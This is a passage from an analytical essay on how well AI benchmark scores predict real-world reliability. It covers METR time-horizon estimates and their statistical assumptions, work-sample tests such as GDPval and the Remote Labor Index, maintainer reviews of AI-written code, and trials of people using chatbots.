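This makes the study the most direct demonstration that equal scores can hide unequal reliability. In the other experiments, a critic can ask whether the altered question was harder or the foreign language caused the errors. Here the questions were identical, each pair of models had the same starting point, and the researchers knew exactly how they had changed one of them. They also tested the main alternative explanations. Warm replies were shorter, but allowing for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. To check whether any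 retraining would reduce reliability as much, they trained models on cold, direct versions of the same replies. The cold models ranged from 3 points worse than the originals to 13 points better. In the 2025 preprint, Ibrahim and colleagues ran this check on two models, and the published version adds GPT-4o.

Bengio and colleagues infer from the study that some harms appear only once a system is in use. That goes further than the evidence, since Ibrahim and colleagues found the errors in a laboratory, mostly with questions from well-known public tests. They showed that MMLU and GSM8K were the wrong tests for this problem. A developer could have caught it before release by asking medical questions in a conversational form and adding a sad remark or a mistaken belief to some of them.

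It is less clear how much the effect matters in commercial products. The models tested are now old, large developers may have better ways to combine warmth with accuracy, and users may seldom mix emotional disclosures with factual questions. Ibrahim and colleagues think their results apply most directly to companionship and counselling apps, whose makers often adapt an existing model with similarly simple methods. Instructing models to be warm, without retraining them, also tended to reduce accuracy, though less consistently. A company that gives a chatbot a new personality therefore can't assume the original model's test results still apply, and should repeat the tests on the version its customers will use.

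## Long tasks: how far agents can be depended on

An agent that repairs a program or books a trip has to take many steps, and one mistake can spoil the result. Bengio and colleagues write in section 1.2 that agents often lose track of their progress as tasks grow longer. Agents also cope badly with surprises, and even a pop-up advertisement on a website can make one fail.

The figures on long tasks come mainly from METR, which measures agents by the length of task they can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Bengio and colleagues report that the best systems of late 2025 succeeded on 50% of software tasks of just over two hours and 80% of tasks of about 25 minutes. They add that these lengths have been doubling about every seven months. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox calls METR's chart of the trend a key reference for the International AI Safety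 Report.

### Timing the tasks on people

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected 170 tasks for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six take a person 30 seconds or less, such as picking which of four listed files is most likely to contain a password. Nearly all the others take between a minute and 30 hours, including seven machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each.

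METR measured the length of each task by timing people doing it. Contractors with an average of about five years' relevant experience attempted the longer tasks, and METR staff did the shortest ones. The length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that a few very slow attempts don't distort much. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes by this measure, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56. The researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks instead of measuring them.

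They then gave the tasks to AI agents, about eight times each, and a program scored every attempt as a success or a failure. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time.

A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's regularly updated results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, also explains that separate jobs don't add up to a longer task, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

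A 50% success rate is less poor than it may sound, because people often failed too. They succeeded in only 286 of their 558 attempts at the longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues calculated the contractors' horizon in the same way as the agents' and got about an hour and a half, although the contractors could spend up to eight hours on a task. Kwa and colleagues think this figure is too low, because the pay scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up and move on to something easier. The figure still shows that an imaginary professional who never fails is the wrong comparison for the agents.

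### The curve and what it predicts

Agents succeed less often on longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues describe the decline with a logistic curve, which has an S shape:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = β(log h − log t)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The variable *x* is the log-odds of success, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). When the task is as long as the horizon, *x* is zero and *p* is one half. Each doubling of the task's length lowers *x* by the same amount.

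Bengio and colleagues quote an 80% success rate on 25-minute tasks and 50% on tasks of "just over two hours". If the log-odds of success fall by the same amount each time task length doubles, the chance of success on a four-hour task is about 38%. With "just over two hours" taken as 135 minutes, the log-odds fall from ln 4, or 1.39, to zero over 2.43 doublings, which is about 0.57 per doubling. Four hours is another 0.83 of a doubling, which brings the log-odds to −0.47.

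This prediction depends on the assumed shape of the curve, which may be wrong. Nguyen and Fithian (*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that every doubling of length adds the same difficulty. They found that longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes, but that difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Moving from a 30-minute horizon to a five-hour one is therefore a much bigger improvement than moving from three minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases.

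METR fits a single curve to tasks of all lengths, so a flat stretch in the middle would make the whole curve too shallow. Success on tasks of several hours would then fall faster than the curve predicts, and the true success rate at four hours would be below 38%.

### How errors add up

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) concerns a simpler way to model long tasks. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of work. Its chance of success is then

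p = 2^(−t/h)

and it halves whenever the task gets longer by *h* minutes, just as a radioactive material loses half its atoms in each half-life. For a horizon of 135 minutes, the chance of a fatal mistake is about 0.5% per minute. The two models agree at 135 minutes and differ everywhere else:

| Prediction for a 50% horizon of 135 minutes | Logistic curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Success at 25 minutes | 80% | 88% |
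| Success at four hours | 38% | 29% |
| Success at eight hours | 26% | 9% |
| 80% horizon | 25 minutes | 43 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 30 seconds | 2 minutes |

If the failure rate is constant, the 50% horizon is always about 3.1 times the 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times as long, which is evidence against a constant failure rate. But in March 2026 METR announced that it had corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a setting that affects how steep the fitted curves are. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) quotes figures from that month for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the original tasks, about 55 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%. The ratio between them is only 2.75, so the evidence against a constant failure rate is weaker than it looked when Bengio and colleagues were writing.

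The rate probably isn't exactly constant, though, because agents both recover from mistakes and make them worse. *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes experiments in which earlier errors made models more likely to err at later steps if they answered without reasoning first. When the model Qwen3 reasoned first, it was still about as accurate at the hundredth turn. Asking a model to reconsider its answers isn't a safe remedy, because it may replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

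Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed attempts and saw signs that newer agents recover better from mistakes. An older version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failures, compared with 2 of 32 for OpenAI's o1. In half of its failures, o1 abandoned the task too early. The samples are small, and o1 was failing at harder tasks, but the results suggest that newer agents get further partly because they detect when something has gone wrong.

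### The same task several times

An agent with an average success rate of 50% might have an even chance of success on every task, or it might always succeed on half the tasks and always fail on the rest.

METR found that GPT-5, which has a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. It failed every time on another third or so and had mixed results on the rest. METR now runs each task six times. An agent with an even chance on every task would succeed in all six runs on only one task in 64, so GPT-5 was much more consistent than such an agent, though not fully consistent.

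This consistency limits the gain from retrying. Suppose an agent has three attempts at each task and a perfect checker picks out a correct result if there is one. If the agent had an even chance on every task, at least one attempt would succeed 1 − 0.5³ = 88% of the time. For GPT-5, assuming even odds on the mixed third, the figure is 1/3 + (1/3 × 0.875), or 63%. More attempts could not raise it above 67%, because a third of the tasks are beyond the agent.

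Consistency is more helpful to a company that wants the same job done every week. A few trial runs will usually show whether the agent can do it, and if it can, the company can depend on it much more than a 50% average suggests. But METR repeated identical tasks, and a real weekly job changes a little each time. The experiments with altered arithmetic problems showed that models that solve one version of a problem may fail at a slightly different one.

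A task's length is only a rough guide to whether a given agent can do it, since the tasks GPT-5 always completed and those it never completed all fell within the same range of lengths.

### Why a 99% horizon is guesswork

Many jobs need success rates far above 80%. Extrapolating the curve to 99% gives a rough horizon of 30 seconds. The log-odds of 99% are ln 99, or about 4.60, which at 0.57 per doubling is about eight doublings below 135 minutes.

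The estimated 99% horizon depends almost entirely on the choice of curve. For a 50% horizon of 135 minutes, a constant failure rate gives a 99% horizon of two minutes, while a logistic curve with the 2.75 ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives nearly five. Across three curves with the same 50% horizon, the estimates differ almost tenfold.

METR has too few tasks of the relevant lengths to settle the matter. The short tasks in the original set took people 30 seconds at most, and most of the others took more than four minutes. Kwa and colleagues also saw a jump in success rates between the two groups, so the curve fits worst in the region where the 99% horizon might lie. If Nguyen and Fithian are right about the flat stretch, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time on 25-minute tasks may do little better on two-minute tasks.

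To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, it would have to complete about 300 independent tasks without a failure, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. METR's enlarged suite has 228 tasks of all lengths, which is too few to show this even if an agent completed every one.

Mistakes in the test also matter more at the 99% level. If the scoring program wrongly rejects one correct answer in a hundred, even a perfect agent can't score above 99%. METR (2026) removed 15 tasks from its suite and revised 53 in January, often because an instruction was confusing, an agent could cheat or the scoring contained an error. Such faults make little difference to a 50% horizon but could badly distort a 99% one. METR gives similar reasons for not publishing a 99% horizon.

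### Which success rate makes the headline

The October 2025 Key Update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), reported that the leading time horizon at a 50% success rate had risen from 18 minutes to over two hours within a year. The list of key developments at the front of the full February 2026 report used an 80% success rate and put the horizon at about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. A reader who missed the difference in success rates might conclude that the horizon had fallen by about three quarters between the two documents.

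The press release for the February report adds to the confusion by giving the length of software tasks that AI can complete as "multiple hours", which fits only the 50% measure. Readers of the press release would get a very different idea of what the same systems could do than readers of the report's opening pages.

Both numbers are valid, but they suit different purposes. A government worried about misuse should look at the 50% horizon, or an even lower threshold, because a criminal may get several tries and needs only one success. An employer deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised needs a higher threshold, often higher than the 80% that Bengio and colleagues called reliable.

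The choice of success threshold barely affects the measured speed of progress. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for the 50% horizon and 204 days for the 80% horizon. The threshold mainly affects when agents reach a given task length. With a 50% horizon of 135 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, the 80% horizon is 2.43 doublings behind, or about 17 months if each doubling takes seven months. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. If so, the 99% horizon would trail the 50% horizon by three to five years at the same pace, depending on which logistic curve is right.

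### Tidy tasks, timed on outsiders

Bengio and colleagues limit their claims to software tasks that are "well-specified" or "well-scoped". This qualification matters because much ordinary work lacks most of the features that make the tasks in METR's original suite easier for agents. A program scores every task in that suite, so each needs a clear goal. Agents don't have to negotiate or compete with anyone. Their environment rarely changes unless they change it, resources are rarely scarce, and a single mistake rarely ruins the task.

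Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much messiness affects agents by rating their longer tasks on 16 factors. Agents did worse on the messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This is some reassurance that the trend holds for messier work, although tasks designed to be scored automatically can't include the messiest kinds.

Time horizons also depend on who was timed. METR's contractors had the right skills but had never seen the projects, whereas most employees know theirs well. Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with maintainers on a few real problems from one of METR's own repositories. One bug took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. The maintainers were between 5 and 18 times as fast.

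The agents' results matched what their horizons predicted only when the researchers measured the problems by how long they took contractors. A horizon of 135 minutes may therefore correspond to between 8 and 27 minutes of work by someone who knows the code. That range is very rough because the comparison involved only a handful of problems, but someone who knows the code would almost certainly need less than 135 minutes. People who hear "two hours" will tend to think of two hours of their own work and so overestimate what the agent can do.

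Other choices could make the published horizons too low. METR ignores failed human attempts when it calculates a task's length, so it may assign a short length to a task that most contractors failed, based on the few who completed it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that taking the failures into account would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the contractors as a group were faster or slower than average by as much as one professional typically differs from another. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which could affect the doubling time as well, but this has not been tested.

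These findings concern software and closely related work. METR has found that time horizons in other fields grow at similar rates but differ greatly in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

### What happened in 2026

The seven-month doubling time was already dated when the International AI Safety Report came out, because it averages over the whole period since 2019. In January 2026, METR published new estimates from its enlarged task suite. The 50% horizon had doubled every 131 days among models released since 2023, and every 89 days among those released since 2024.

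The new tasks also changed the estimated horizons of existing models. GPT-5's rose by 55%, although the model was the same. In early March, Cotra (2026) gave the horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's newest large model, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | Task suite | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Original, 170 tasks | 2.3 hours | 1.1 to 4.7 hours |
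| GPT-5 | Enlarged, 228 tasks | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Enlarged, 228 tasks | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Enlarged, 228 tasks | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The intervals grew so wide because the best agents were failing too few of the tasks. The enlarged suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them. By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with this suite.

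METR responded by building harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on 20 November that public models had reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the earlier pace. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed that the leading horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By March Cotra thought this was much too cautious, but it was close to the 27 hours reported in November.

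The horizon has grown twelvefold in the 15 months since METR measured GPT-5, from the "just over two hours" in the International AI Safety Report to 27 hours, doubling about every four months. With GPT-5's revised horizon of 3.6 hours as the starting point, the doubling time is about five months. Neither figure is exact because the tasks changed, but both are clearly shorter than seven months.

### Projects of several days

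Using the 80% measure, Bengio and colleagues projected that AI systems could complete tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030 if the trend continued. If the 80% horizon starts at half an hour in late 2025 and doubles every seven months, it reaches two hours in January 2027, about six hours by the end of that year, and 70 hours, or nearly nine working days, in January 2030.

The 27-hour figure uses the 50% measure, so it isn't a fair test of these projections. Dividing it by the ratios discussed above, 2.75 and 5.4, gives an 80% horizon of roughly five to ten hours. This is only an estimate, and the ratio may be different for the new tasks. Even the lower end means agents reached "several hours" before 2027. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the 80% horizon will pass 24 hours, or three working days, in the spring or summer of 2027, about three years ahead of the projection.

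Table 1.4 lists "independently executing multi-day projects" among the things that AI cannot do. This is out of date for checkable software tasks, since the best public models now complete about half of METR's 27-hour tasks, equivalent to more than three working days, on their own. The item is still reasonable as a statement about dependability, because few managers would accept a roughly even chance of failure on three days' work. It may also hold for projects whose success is hard to check, although Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

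Figures from inside the AI companies are much lower. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI examined how far agents were speeding up its own work. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. That implies a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's figure.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison at 80% success and finds an even larger gap, with METR-style horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on a general capabilities index, so the exact ratios are somewhat uncertain. The gap at 50% doesn't depend on that estimate.

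Part of the gap may arise because insiders finish tasks faster than outsiders. If OpenAI measured its tasks in its own researchers' time, METR's 27 hours would become between 1.5 and 5.4 hours, using the ratios from the repository experiment. OpenAI's result falls within that range. This adjustment can't account for all of a 33-fold gap, and the messiness of real research is an obvious possible explanation for the rest.

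The agents' success at OpenAI also depended heavily on the type of work. They succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks for inference (running models after training). A company considering an agent for a particular job will learn more from trying it on that job several times than from any published time horizon.

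## Samples of real work: can the output be used?

Several research groups have tested AI systems on samples of paid work, or realistic imitations of it, to see whether anyone could use the output. Two of these tests gave very different results in late 2025. On GDPval, experts rated the best model's work as good as or better than a professional's almost half the time. On the Remote Labor Index, the best agent produced acceptable work on one project in 40.

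### Simulated offices and professional cases

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a small software company, where an agent has to browse internal websites, write code, run programs and message its colleagues. Language models play the colleagues, according to *TheMCPCompany* (2025), a later benchmark that reuses the same office. A script checks each task at several points and gives partial credit for unfinished work. The best agent completed 30% of the tasks on its own, including many of the simpler ones, but could not complete the long and difficult ones.

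*OdysseyBench* (2025) tests agents on ordinary office software, such as Word, Excel, email and calendars. An agent has to find the relevant details in a long history of interactions and then use several programs to finish the task. Of the 602 tasks, 300 come from real use cases and 302 are synthetic. Synthetic tasks are easier to produce in bulk, but they are weaker evidence about real work because they don't come from anyone's actual needs.

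The AI company Mercor has published two tests of professional work. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 400 cases, divided equally among investment banking, management consulting, corporate law and primary care medicine. GPT-5 scored highest, at 67%. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) used 480 longer tasks, written by bankers, consultants and lawyers, in which agents had to work through files in several applications. The best of eight agents, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, succeeded on only 24% at the first attempt. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, but newer models scored far lower once they had to find and handle the material themselves.

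*UpBench* (2025) uses real jobs from the freelancing website Upwork. Experts choose the jobs, write the marking criteria and evaluate the results. They also give feedback, so researchers can study whether an agent improves after criticism. Most tests of AI allow only one attempt, although freelancers can usually revise their work.

### GDPval: work compared with a professional's

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to turn their own work into 1,320 tasks. The tasks cover 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers and shipping clerks, in nine large sectors of the US economy. Each consists of a request, often with reference files, and the professional's finished work. Some of the manufacturing tasks, for example, include detailed drawings with exact measurements and a request for a redesign that improves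 visibility and shortens walking distances.

For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the AI's work with the professional's. They weren't told which was which, but they could sometimes guess, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally gave its own name. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the professional's work in 47.6% of comparisons. GPT-5 did so in 39%.

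Work can lose a comparison and still be usable. When a new group of experts looked at a sample of GPT-5's losses, they preferred GPT-5's version in 23% of cases, which shows how much these judgements vary. They rated almost half of the losses as usable but weaker than the professional's work, and about 29% as bad or catastrophic. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so roughly 18% of all its work (0.61 × 0.29) was unfit for use.

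About 3% of the losses were catastrophic, meaning the work contained something like a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. These failures were roughly one in 50 of everything GPT-5 produced. An office could have used most of GPT-5's work, but someone would have had to check all of it to find the dangerous pieces.

Patwardhan and colleagues estimated what this checking costs. A professional needs 404 minutes for an average task, and an expert needs 109 minutes to review the AI's version, which GPT-5 produces in about 4.5 minutes. Suppose the expert uses GPT-5's version if it is good enough, which happens 39% of the time, and otherwise does the whole task by hand. The expected time is

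4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404) = 360 minutes

This saves about 11% of the expert's time. The older GPT-4o was good enough on only 12.5% of tasks, and the same calculation gives 464 minutes, so using it would slow the expert down. A model as fast as GPT-5 has to succeed on about 28% of tasks before it saves any time.

The estimate is too pessimistic about weak drafts, which an expert can often repair instead of starting again, and too optimistic about catastrophic mistakes, because it leaves out the damage they do when the expert misses them.

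### The Remote Labor Index: work a client would accept

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on complete freelance projects. The researchers, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, bought most of the projects from experienced Upwork freelancers. The final set has 240 projects, including product animations, architectural drawings, games and data analysis. Each comes with a brief, input files and the freelancer's finished work. In total, the projects took people more than 6,000 hours.

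Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The AI's work is allowed small flaws if the freelancer's has similar ones. The best agent, Manus, had its work accepted on six of 240 projects (2.5%). Those six were worth $1,720 of the roughly $144,000 total, so Manus succeeded mainly on cheaper work.

In one project, the agent gets a scanned floor plan, photographs and some measurements of an apartment and has to design parts of its interior. It must produce three versions of the bathroom, each with at least three realistic images, a board of materials and a 3D model. It must also draw six furniture layouts, choose one and add plans for its lighting, electrical equipment and floor finishes. The parts have to match, because a builder has little use for an attractive picture of a bathroom if the measurements are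 wrong.

GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, used an image generator to make a good-looking picture for this project, but its actual 3D model was malformed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

Many of the failures in the original study were more basic. About 18% of the AI's submissions had corrupted, empty or unusable files, and 36% were incomplete, such as an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Evaluators found poor quality in 46%.

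Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed with each other 94% of the time, but two people who each rejected 97% of projects at random would agree about as often. Better evidence comes from two of the researchers, who re-examined 50 randomly chosen comparisons and found no wrongful rejections. But a sample of 50 can't rule out an error rate of up to 5.8%, which is more than the 2.5% score. The true score could therefore have been as high as about 8%, still far below the scores on GDPval.

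Scores on the Index rose quickly. Less than a year after the original results, the Center for AI Safety reported success rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% (38 projects) for Claude Fable 5.

Part of the increase comes from giving the newer agents more resources. The original agents spent an average of $2.34 per project, whereas the newer ones could spend $50, or $150 for Fable 5. The newer agents could also work for up to 24 hours with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent criticised their work before they submitted it. A company could provide all of this too, so the newer figures are a better guide to what AI can do.

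These results don't show how much money Fable 5 would save. If it spent its full $150 budget on every project, each acceptable one would cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for a freelancer's. Actual spending is lower because most projects finish within the budget, but the $950 estimate leaves out the cost of finding the 16% of projects that are good enough.

### Why the two tests disagreed

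The gap wasn't due to testing different models. GPT-5 took both tests and did more than 20 times as well on GDPval.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals' own work, rewritten as tasks | Complete projects, mostly from freelancers |
| Median time for a person | 5 hours (graded tasks) | 11.5 hours |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets and slides, with some audio, video and design files | 3D models, videos, graphics, audio, architectural drawings and games |
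| Context supplied | Full instructions and any reference files | Full brief and any input files |
| Pass standard | Better than the professional's work, or as good | Acceptable to a reasonable client in place of the freelancer's work |
| GPT-5's score | 39% | 1.7% |

The pass standards can't explain the gap either. GDPval counts work as a loss if it is usable but weaker than the professional's. If the experts had judged only whether GPT-5's work was usable, about 82% would have passed, and the gap between the two tests would have been even wider.

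Both tests also supply everything the AI needs to know, which makes them easier than many real jobs. Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 prompts that were 42% of the original length, leaving out details such as where to find particular data in the files. The model did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context. An employee can ask a colleague what a manager meant by a vague request, but neither test includes this.

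Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, make a similar point for the research group Epoch AI. They expect progress on GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents to correlate with real usefulness. But they argue that even high scores wouldn't mean AI could take over whole professions, because the tasks are so self-contained.

Task length probably explains only a little of the gap. Models did worse on GDPval's longer tasks, but the Center for AI Safety found that success on the Index did not fall as projects got longer. An agent may fail to transcribe music that a professional could transcribe quickly, yet take minutes to produce digital art that would take a professional hours. Time horizons assume that longer tasks are harder, so they fit this kind of work badly.

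The most important difference seems to be the type of work. GDPval contains a lot of writing and analysis, which language models do well. The Index contains much more design, video and 3D modelling, where an agent has to view its work in specialised software to find mistakes. Mazeika and colleagues also left out content writing and related categories, partly because AI could already do many of those projects. Agents' few successes on the Index included report writing and code for interactive charts, which are closer to GDPval's tasks.

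The 2.5% therefore doesn't estimate how much remote work AI could do. Leaving out most writing made the score lower than it would be for a typical mix of freelance jobs. But the Index also excludes jobs that involve teamwork or talking with clients, which agents might have found even harder. GDPval's 47.6% has the same limitation, because it covers only computer work that needs no private data, special software or contact with other people.

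### Code that passes its tests

Both tests depend on human graders, who are slow and expensive. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing them with an AI judge, which it had adjusted to match human verdicts on earlier models. The judge ranked newer models in roughly the right order but greatly overstated their success. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human graders passed 6.3% and 8.3%. A judge that can't use 3D software properly won't notice when a picture doesn't match the 3D model behind it.

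Automatic grading is much more common in software, where a program can test whether code works. METR's *Research Update* (2025), Rein's study of code that worked but still needed tidying, measured how much such grading misses. Rein took 18 requests for changes from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and Hypothesis. The changes had each taken the projects' maintainers, who look after the code and decide what goes into it, between 20 minutes and four hours, and averaged 1.3 hours. One request was for a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji, which a computer may store as several characters.

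An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted every request. METR ran its code against the original human programmers' tests, which the agent couldn't see. The code passed in 38% of attempts, give or take 19 percentage points. METR staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 requests and concluded that none was ready to go into the project. They estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to fix each one.

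Four of the 15 had passed all the automatic tests, but even those needed about 26 minutes of repairs, a third of the average time the maintainers had taken to do the whole job. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, three had formatting problems, and one didn't perform its main function correctly.

Four rejections out of four is weak evidence about how often working code is unusable. Even if reviewers accepted half of such code, they would reject all four pieces one time in 16. The reviewers weren't the projects' own maintainers, and the repair times were rough estimates. Large open-source projects also have stricter standards than much private software, so a company might have accepted some of the same code.

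METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) dealt with several of these weaknesses. A PR (pull request) is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging means accepting it. Four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The changes came from five models and addressed 95 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark.

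The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore treated 68% as a full score, so a model with a 34% approval rate would get 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24 points lower with maintainers than with the automatic tests, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed. Some rejections were about style, but others were for changes that broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

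The adjusted figures are uncertain because the adjustment relies on only 47 human-written changes. The true approval rate for such changes could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, so the model's adjusted score of 50% could be anywhere from 42% to 62%. But the gap between maintainers and automatic tests doesn't depend on the adjustment, since without it the average gap was even larger, at 35 points.

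The 2026 result is also more favourable to AI than the 2025 result, perhaps because the changes were much smaller. The human versions averaged about 17 lines, compared with more than 500 in 2025.

METR doesn't interpret the rejections as a fixed limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt, whereas human programmers can usually revise a change after a maintainer comments on it. Better instructions might also prevent many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. But an agent that scores 60% on a benchmark will probably solve fewer than 60% of a company's software problems unaided.

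### The results that the capabilities chapter leaves out

In section 1.2, Bengio and colleagues cite tests of economically valuable tasks (GDPval) and remote work (the Remote Labor Index) as part of the effort to make evaluations more realistic. They give no results from these tests in chapter 1 or the executive summary. The same passage describes what METR found in 2025, but omits that the study had 18 tasks and that only four of the reviewed pieces of code had passed their tests.

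This leaves a large gap in the chapter's argument. Readers learn that models score above 80% on graduate-level science questions and that test scores often overstate usefulness, but not by how much. GPT-5's scores of 39% and 1.7% would have given them some idea, and shown how strongly the answer depends on the type of work. A minister who hears the 2.5% figure from a sceptic or the 47.6% figure from a salesperson won't learn about the other from the chapter.

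There were good reasons for caution. Both papers were only about two months old when the report stopped collecting evidence, so other researchers had little time to examine them. OpenAI produced GDPval and used it to test its own models, and Scale AI, which helped produce the Index, sells services to AI developers. Either result alone would be misleading, and the Index's result was out of date within months.

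But Bengio and colleagues accept similar drawbacks elsewhere. They quote GPT-5's score on FrontierMath, which OpenAI paid for, and time horizons, even though these had been doubling about every seven months. They could have given GPT-5's scores on both work tests, and the kinds of work each test covers, in a sentence or two.

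## Trials with human users: does AI help people work?

Many people who use AI at work ask for help with part of a project, then check the answer and fix what is wrong. Whether this saves time depends on the person as well as the AI, so a test of the AI alone can't show it.

Comparing employees who use AI with colleagues who don't can also mislead, because the people keenest to use AI may already be faster workers. A randomised trial avoids this by randomly assigning which people may use AI, or which tasks they may use it for. With enough people or tasks, the two groups will be similar in other ways, so AI is the most likely reason for any large difference in their results. Those results also reflect the time people spend writing prompts, waiting and correcting mistakes, which benchmark scores leave out.

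The main weakness of trials is limited external validity, which means their results may not hold outside the experiment. For example, results from students using last year's chatbot may not apply to lawyers using this year's.

### The same questions, with and without a person

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) measured how much difference a person makes to a benchmark result. The researchers took 396 questions on maths, physics and moral judgement from the MMLU exams and first tested two models on them without human users: OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. They then recruited online workers to answer the questions by chatting with one of the two models, assigned at random.

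Without human users, GPT-4o scored 25 percentage points higher than Llama on average. Among people using the chatbots, the gap was nine points if they used the chatbot from the start and five if they first tried the question themselves.

One reason is that a benchmark gives the model the complete question and every answer option, while people often left some of this out. The person more or less copied out the question, got an answer and submitted it in only 34% of conversations. Chang and colleagues also examined over 300 conversations in which people ended up with a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always got right on its own. GPT-4o had given the right answer in 36% of them. In the rest it gave a wrong answer or no clear answer, often because the person had asked a slightly different question or left out something important.

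People also corrected some of the models' mistakes. With Llama, they were more accurate than the model alone on 44% of questions and less accurate on 39%. With GPT-4o, they were more accurate on 15% and less accurate on 57%.

The chatbots still helped far more than they hurt. People who first tried a question alone then corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, someone who gets 50 out of 100 questions right alone would gain 27 and lose five, for a score of 72.

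Bengio and colleagues conclude from this kind of evidence that a model's accuracy alone doesn't reliably predict how well a person will do with it. ChatBench supports this for individual questions. The correlation between the model's accuracy and its users' accuracy was only about 0.45, but would have been around 0.9 if the two differed only by chance. However, people also did better with the stronger model, and a study of two models can't show how often models would rank differently when people use them.

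Part of the gap also comes from the format of the test. The models' scores differed from those of people using them by an average of 21 points when the models could answer only with a letter, and by 10 points when they could answer freely. A more realistic test of the model therefore removes about half of the gap without needing human participants. The remaining gap may be smaller for people asking their own questions, since these workers were answering set questions for a bonus of 10 cents per correct answer.

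### Experienced programmers on their own projects

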